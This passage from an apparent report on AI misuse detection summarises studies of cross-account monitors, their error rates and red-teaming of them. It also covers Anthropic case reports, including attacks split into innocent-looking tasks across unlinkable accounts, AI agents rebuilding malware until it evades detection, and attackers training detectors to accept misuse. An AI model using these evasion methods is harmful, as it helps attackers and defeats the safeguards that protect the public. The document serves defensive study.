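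These users were simulated, and the test assumed that the company could trace all of a person's requests to one account. The detector also wrongly flagged more innocent users when harmful requests made up a smaller share of each misuser's history, and real misusers may well use chatbots for ordinary tasks too.

In a follow-up study, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) dropped the assumption of a single account and built a monitor for hacking campaigns spread over many accounts. The monitor gives each request a suspicion score, then uses embeddings to group it with similar requests from other accounts. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether they belong to one campaign. This is a hybrid method, because it looks for unusual clusters but relies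 on a model's judgement of what is harmful.

The researchers hid simulated campaigns among real and synthetic records of harmless use. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of the campaigns and wrongly refused something in 1.47% of the harmless conversations. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught 55% at the same error rate. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught between 81% and 87%, at error rates of 2.4% to 3.1%.

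This is an improvement, but even in the harder test, misuse was 1,000 times as common as in the example of 10 million requests. At an error rate of 1.47%, a service would wrongly interrupt 147,000 of every 10 million harmless conversations. The monitor's advantage also shrank as harmless traffic grew. Brown and colleagues say that the monitor helps against distributed misuse but does not solve the problem.

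Six testers with white-box access then attacked the monitor for two months. They found that some false positives occurred because ambiguous conversations stayed in its memory too long, and the researchers corrected this. The monitor also turned out to catch ordinary jailbreaks, because people developing a jailbreak tend to try several versions of it, even when they switch accounts.

Linking accounts remains the weak point. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that when a task was split among accounts the service could not link, none of ten monitoring policies could reliably stop it while keeping wrongful refusals within set limits.

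### What companies' misuse reports measure

AI companies investigate such patterns. Brown and colleagues describe a 2025 espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about thirty organisations and divided the work into innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic later identified the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes the company's usual process for investigating misuse but does not measure how much misuse the process finds. Leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. Investigators examine the activity, try to establish who is behind it, ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve the company's defences.

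Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and classified the techniques their users had tried. It selected these accounts from a larger set of bans because they had enough detail to study. The analysis can show what those users did, but calculating a detection rate would also require knowing how many misusers Anthropic never noticed.

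Anthropic's latest report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says it selected the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, so the report doesn't show which kinds of misuse are common.

Anomaly detection may catch attackers whose malware evades signatures. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents monitor whether security products detected its malware and, if they did, modify and rebuild it until it escaped detection. But the group also copied whole mailboxes from its victims, and a sudden bulk export may stand out however often the attackers change their software.

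In another case, suspected members of an extortion network used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A detector with a record of how the key's owner normally used it might flag the difference. One of Axelsson's main hopes for anomaly detection was that it would catch people using someone else's identity.

### Privacy, fairness and changing habits

To find patterns across weeks or accounts, a company has to keep information about people's conversations and compare it with other people's. Many users tell chatbots about their health, work or marriages. The company can limit the intrusion by storing scores or embeddings and deleting them soon, but investigators still need to read some conversations to interpret an alert. Requiring proof of identity would make accounts easier to link, but it would exclude people who lack documents or have good reason to stay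 anonymous.

Some users will trigger more false alarms than others. The perplexity studies suggest that people who misspell words, mix languages or paste in code are more likely to trigger a filter. A detector trained on typical accounts may similarly flag a toxicologist, a crime novelist or a security tester just because few other people ask such questions. Comparing each account with its own history would help regular users but not new ones, whose accounts have no history.

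The harm from a false alarm depends on what follows it. An extra automatic check delays an innocent user by perhaps a second. In Brown and colleagues' 2026 test, about 99% of requests had almost no added delay, because the monitor seldom used its slower review. But someone whose account is suspended can lose days of work. On the figures in the example of 10 million requests, more than 99.9% of automatic suspensions would be mistakes, so an anomaly score alone is a poor reason to ban anyone.

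Human review is fairer but slow. It helps against a campaign that lasts for weeks but does little when the attacker needs only one answer. The same is true of retraining a filter after a successful attack.

Normal behaviour also changes. Usage may jump when a company releases a new model, and it falls in the summer when students are away. A detector trained on last spring's traffic will raise more false alarms by autumn, so the company has to keep retraining it. Axelsson warned that an attacker may train such a system to accept illegitimate activity as ordinary. This can also happen without any plan, because undetected misuse becomes part of the data that defines normal behaviour.
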